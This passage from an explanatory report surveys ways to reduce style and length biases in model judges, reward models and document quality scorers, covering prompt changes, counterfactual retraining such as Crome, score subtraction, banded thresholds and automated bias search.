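The simplest remedy is to tell the scorer to ignore length or style. This adds only a sentence to the prompt, but the model may not follow it. The judges in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* marked down informal language even though they were instructed not to.

Worked examples are more specific. A prompt could show the passage that praises cheating with a score of 0 and the plain account of honesty with a score of 5, and justify each score only by the conduct described. It should include both, because a model that saw only the first might learn to give low scores to moral vocabulary.

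A developer can also change the rubric's criteria. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's article introducing the dataset, explains that the team didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers, so it focused the rubric on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. The team also had Llama reason about each point separately instead of choosing one overall rating. This format worked best of those it tried.

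The article doesn't compare technical pages' scores with and without the school-level wording, so the size of the effect is unknown. The wording can also exclude advanced material that is educational, although Hugging Face says that a threshold of 3 kept some of it. The resulting classifier still gives pages higher scores after they are rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, so a rubric that targets one surface feature can leave the scorer dependent on another.

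For a value score, the equivalent change would be to define each level by conduct. A definition such as "someone gives up an advantage to treat another person fairly, or the text recommends doing so" is harder to satisfy with vocabulary alone than "promotes ethical behaviour", which can lead a model to look for ethical language.

Soumik compared several prompting strategies for model judges, measuring how often the judges agreed with people about 400 pairs of chatbot answers. The largest gain was for Claude Sonnet 4, whose agreement rose 11.5 percentage points, from 58.0% to 69.5%, when the prompt asked for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning and the judge saw each pair in both orders. The main comparison covered 20 combinations of model and strategy, so a few could look successful by chance. After a correction for this, only two gains were significant in a standard paired test: Claude's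 11.5 points and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same strategy. A regression in the same paper adds a third, 7.3 points for Claude with step-by-step reasoning alone.

Better agreement with people doesn't necessarily mean less bias. The strategy that most improved agreement also increased the preference for padding in four of the five judges. None of the strategies Soumik describes tells the judge to ignore length or style.

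The results for formatting are similar. Soumik presented the same answers in plain prose and in Markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold text. Soumik then subtracted the share of pairs in which the judge chose prose from the share in which it chose Markdown.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Rubric and reasoning, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.60 | +0.74 |
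| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +0.49 | +0.73 |

Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before a judge sees them. A developer could do this for web documents by stripping headings and other markup. This would take almost no resources, but it may make very long documents harder to follow.

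The most relevant test for shortcuts used about 200 pairs in which the worse answer had some superficial appeal. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, but adding a rubric lowered Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. That drop could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons, but it matters for value scores because they always use a rubric and often come from models of this kind.

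A developer can afford longer prompts if a small classifier does most of the scoring, because the large model then labels only a sample. Soumik's best strategy cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude. At those prices, labelling 500,000 documents would cost about $500 with Gemini or $7,500 with Claude, if the documents were about as long as the answer pairs.

### Training on texts that separate style from substance

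If style and substance go together in a scorer's training data, the most direct remedy is to add examples that separate them.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried this on reward models, after measuring how much four of them and three model judges preferred five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and vagueness. They had the models choose between double rewrites made by GPT-4o. For 100 pairs per feature, three people also made the same choice. The team then calculated two rates:

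skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority of people's

A reward model's skew toward a feature can't be shown to be bias without comparing it with human choices. The reward models preferred the version with more list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about as often. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features.

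To find the source of these preferences, the team examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models learned these imbalances and amplified them.

The figures for jargon suggest a slightly different explanation. The reward models scored the version with jargon higher in 47.5% of the rewritten pairs, no more often than annotators preferred jargon in the training data. But people who saw the rewritten pairs preferred it in only 20.9%. In ordinary answers, jargon often comes with expertise, but the rewrites added jargon without adding expertise. The models may have applied a preference that was reasonable in their training data to pairs where it no longer made sense. A value scorer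 could misapply a preference for moral words in the same way.

The team then retrained the reward models. For each feature, it took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the answer annotators had rejected. Each model trained on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

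The averages hide large differences between features. All the figures below are changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

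The models' agreement with people clearly improved only on vagueness and jargon, and may have worsened on lists and sycophancy. Before retraining, the models had preferred lists about as often as people did and sycophancy less often, so reducing those preferences moved the models further from people.

This overcorrection probably happens because the new pairs always put the feature in the worse answer. A model trained on them can learn to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. Likewise, a value scorer whose new training examples all praised cheating might learn to mark down sincere apologies and sermons.

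Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine pairs that should get different scores with pairs that should get the same score. Their method, Crome, starts by having a language model list the qualities that ought to matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy. The model then rewrites the answer to improve or damage one of them, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The remaining pairs have the label "tie". For these, training minimizes

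tie loss = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

Crome makes its standard tie pairs by placing two existing answers under an unrelated question, where both are equally useless whatever their style. It also tried two kinds of rewritten tie. One pairs an answer with its paraphrase. The other changes the worse answer's content to match the better one's but keeps the worse answer's style.

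Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, as the base. Ordinary training reached 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method for making reward models robust, reached 82.5%. Most of the improvement over RRM came from questions about safety (74.7% to 87.1%) and reasoning (87.3% to 94.4%). On a set of difficult conversations, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons across base models and types of reward model.

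Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on reWordBench, which rewords the test items or adds irrelevant text while preserving their meaning. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, but much of its lead reflects its higher accuracy on the original items. Crome lost 19.8% of its original accuracy on the changed items and RRM lost 21.5%, so Crome was only slightly less sensitive to these changes. Training on ties that matched the better answer's content worked best on reWordBench, while training on the unrelated-question ties worked best on RewardBench.

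A web document doesn't answer a question, so a document scorer would need ties made by rewriting. For the four passages about the mechanic, the training targets would be a 5-point difference between the honest and cheating versions and no difference between the versions with and without moral words. The safety guard HaloGuard 1.0 already learns from a related kind of pair, though it screens users' requests rather than documents.

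The labels for these pairs should come from people or from how the pairs were constructed, because a large model that rated each rewrite anew could pass its own stylistic biases on to the scorer.

Retraining the classifier would take little compute, especially in a design like FineWeb-Edu's, where only the last layer is trained. Most of the effort would go into having people check the rewrites. The last layer can only use what the embedding contains, though, so it may be unable to separate conduct from tone. The developer should also use rewrites to test the retrained scorer, because NCSOFT's corrected reward model looked better in a naive comparison than in a double rewrite.

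### Subtracting the surface features

A developer who can't retrain a scorer can try to correct its output. The usual method is to estimate how much a surface feature adds to the score and subtract that amount:

adjusted score = score − β · feature

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval applies a similar correction to a model judge. The correction takes almost no compute, but its result depends on how the developer estimates β.

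In the earlier corpus of mechanic passages, words and conduct agree 90% of the time, and the scorer gives 3 points for conduct and 2 for moral words. Passages with moral words average 4.7 points and the others 0.3, so a regression of the score on moral words gives a β of 4.4. The shortcut accounts for 2 of those points, and the other 2.4 appear because passages with moral words usually describe decent conduct.

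| Passage | Original score | After subtracting 4.4 for moral words | After subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised honesty | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Plain honesty | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Praised cheating | 2 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Plain cheating | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 4.4 does more harm than good. Praised honesty scored 5 points more than plain cheating before the subtraction but only 0.6 more after it, so a little random error could reverse their order. The correlation between score and conduct falls from 0.97 to 0.60. The same procedure would reduce even a perfect scorer's correlation from 1 to 0.60.

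If moral words add 2 points to a document's score, subtracting 2 removes the shortcut without changing how conduct affects the score. To find that number, the developer needs a rewriting experiment or a regression that includes accurate human ratings of conduct. But one number may not suit every document. If moral words add 3 points to a polished essay and 1 to a forum post, subtracting 2 from both leaves the essay's score 1 point too high and the post's 1 point too low.

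### Setting thresholds within bands

A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and compare each document only with others of similar length and register. To do this, the developer sorts the corpus into bands and keeps the same share of each.

In the earlier example of equally decent rough and polished documents, thresholds of about 2.8 for rough documents and 3.1 for polished ones would keep 9.1% of each. A single threshold of 3 would keep the same total, but more of the documents kept would be polished.

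The method works there because the two groups are equally decent. Suppose instead that 20 of 100 forum posts and 80 of 100 charity pages are worth keeping, and that the scorer ranks them all perfectly. A single threshold could keep exactly those 100 documents. Keeping the top half of each group would admit 30 forum posts that aren't worth keeping and discard 30 charity pages that are.

A better rule is to have people rate a sample from each band, estimate the share that should be kept, and set the band's threshold to keep that share. If the true share is around 20%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 ratings per band. Combining four length ranges with six registers would make 24 bands and require roughly 6,000 ratings, which is affordable for a large pretraining project but not trivial.

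Sorting documents by register is feasible on a large scale. Wettig and colleagues' classifiers already sort web pages into 24 formats. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses the same topics and formats for Romanian text, and has separate labels for educational quality and the education level a reader would need. Such labels could define the bands, though a format like "news article" still includes both formal and informal writing.

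Lowering the threshold for the whole corpus is simpler and also reduces the imbalance. In the example of rough and polished documents, the polished share of the selection falls from 63% at a threshold of 3 to 58% at a threshold of 2. But the lower threshold also lets in many more documents with lower scores. Hugging Face released educational datasets at both thresholds, with 1.3 trillion tokens at 3 and 5.4 trillion at 2.

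### Searching for unknown shortcuts

Subtraction and banding require the developer to know which feature to correct. BiasScope, the automatic search by Lai and colleagues, looks for features that nobody has thought to test. It has examined only judges that compare pairs of answers. The search starts with a list of seven known biases and repeats these steps up to four times:

1. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to include a bias from the list.
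2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more of its preferences.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest, and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher adds each new bias to the worse answers in JudgeBench, a separate test with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

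The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match a source's wording exactly. The biases raised the error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points on average. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones had fewer biases.

The number of biases is probably too high, because any rise in the error rate counts as a bias, however small. A feature with no effect could be counted about half the time by chance. The average rise is probably too large to be due to chance, but a developer should retest each bias on new examples before trying to correct it.

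Some of the effect may also come from length. The rewrites were longer than the originals, and on RewardBench they raised Llama 3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. Most of that rise disappeared when Lai and colleagues cut the rewrites to the original length, which brought the error rate down to 27.9%, though they take the remaining rise as evidence that length isn't the main cause. Cutting off an answer's ending also makes it worse, so we can't tell from this test how much of the effect was due to length.

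The team also used the biases to create training data, again by adding them to worse answers. The table gives error rates on RewardBench.

| Judge | No further training | Ordinary preference data | Data with added biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.5% | 23.2% | 20.3% |

Training Mistral on the augmented data worked much better than training it on the ordinary data, but mainly because the ordinary data made it a worse judge. The augmented data improved both judges by only about one percentage point over no further training.

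To use this search on a document scorer, a developer would need to change the test in step 4. The developer should add each candidate feature to both decent and harmful documents, with a neutral rewrite for comparison, and look for score changes in either direction so that the search also finds features the scorer penalizes.

A distilled classifier also outputs scores without explanations, so the teacher has nothing to read in step 3. The developer could instead give the teacher the documents where the classifier and human raters disagree most, and ask what the ones the classifier overrated have in common.
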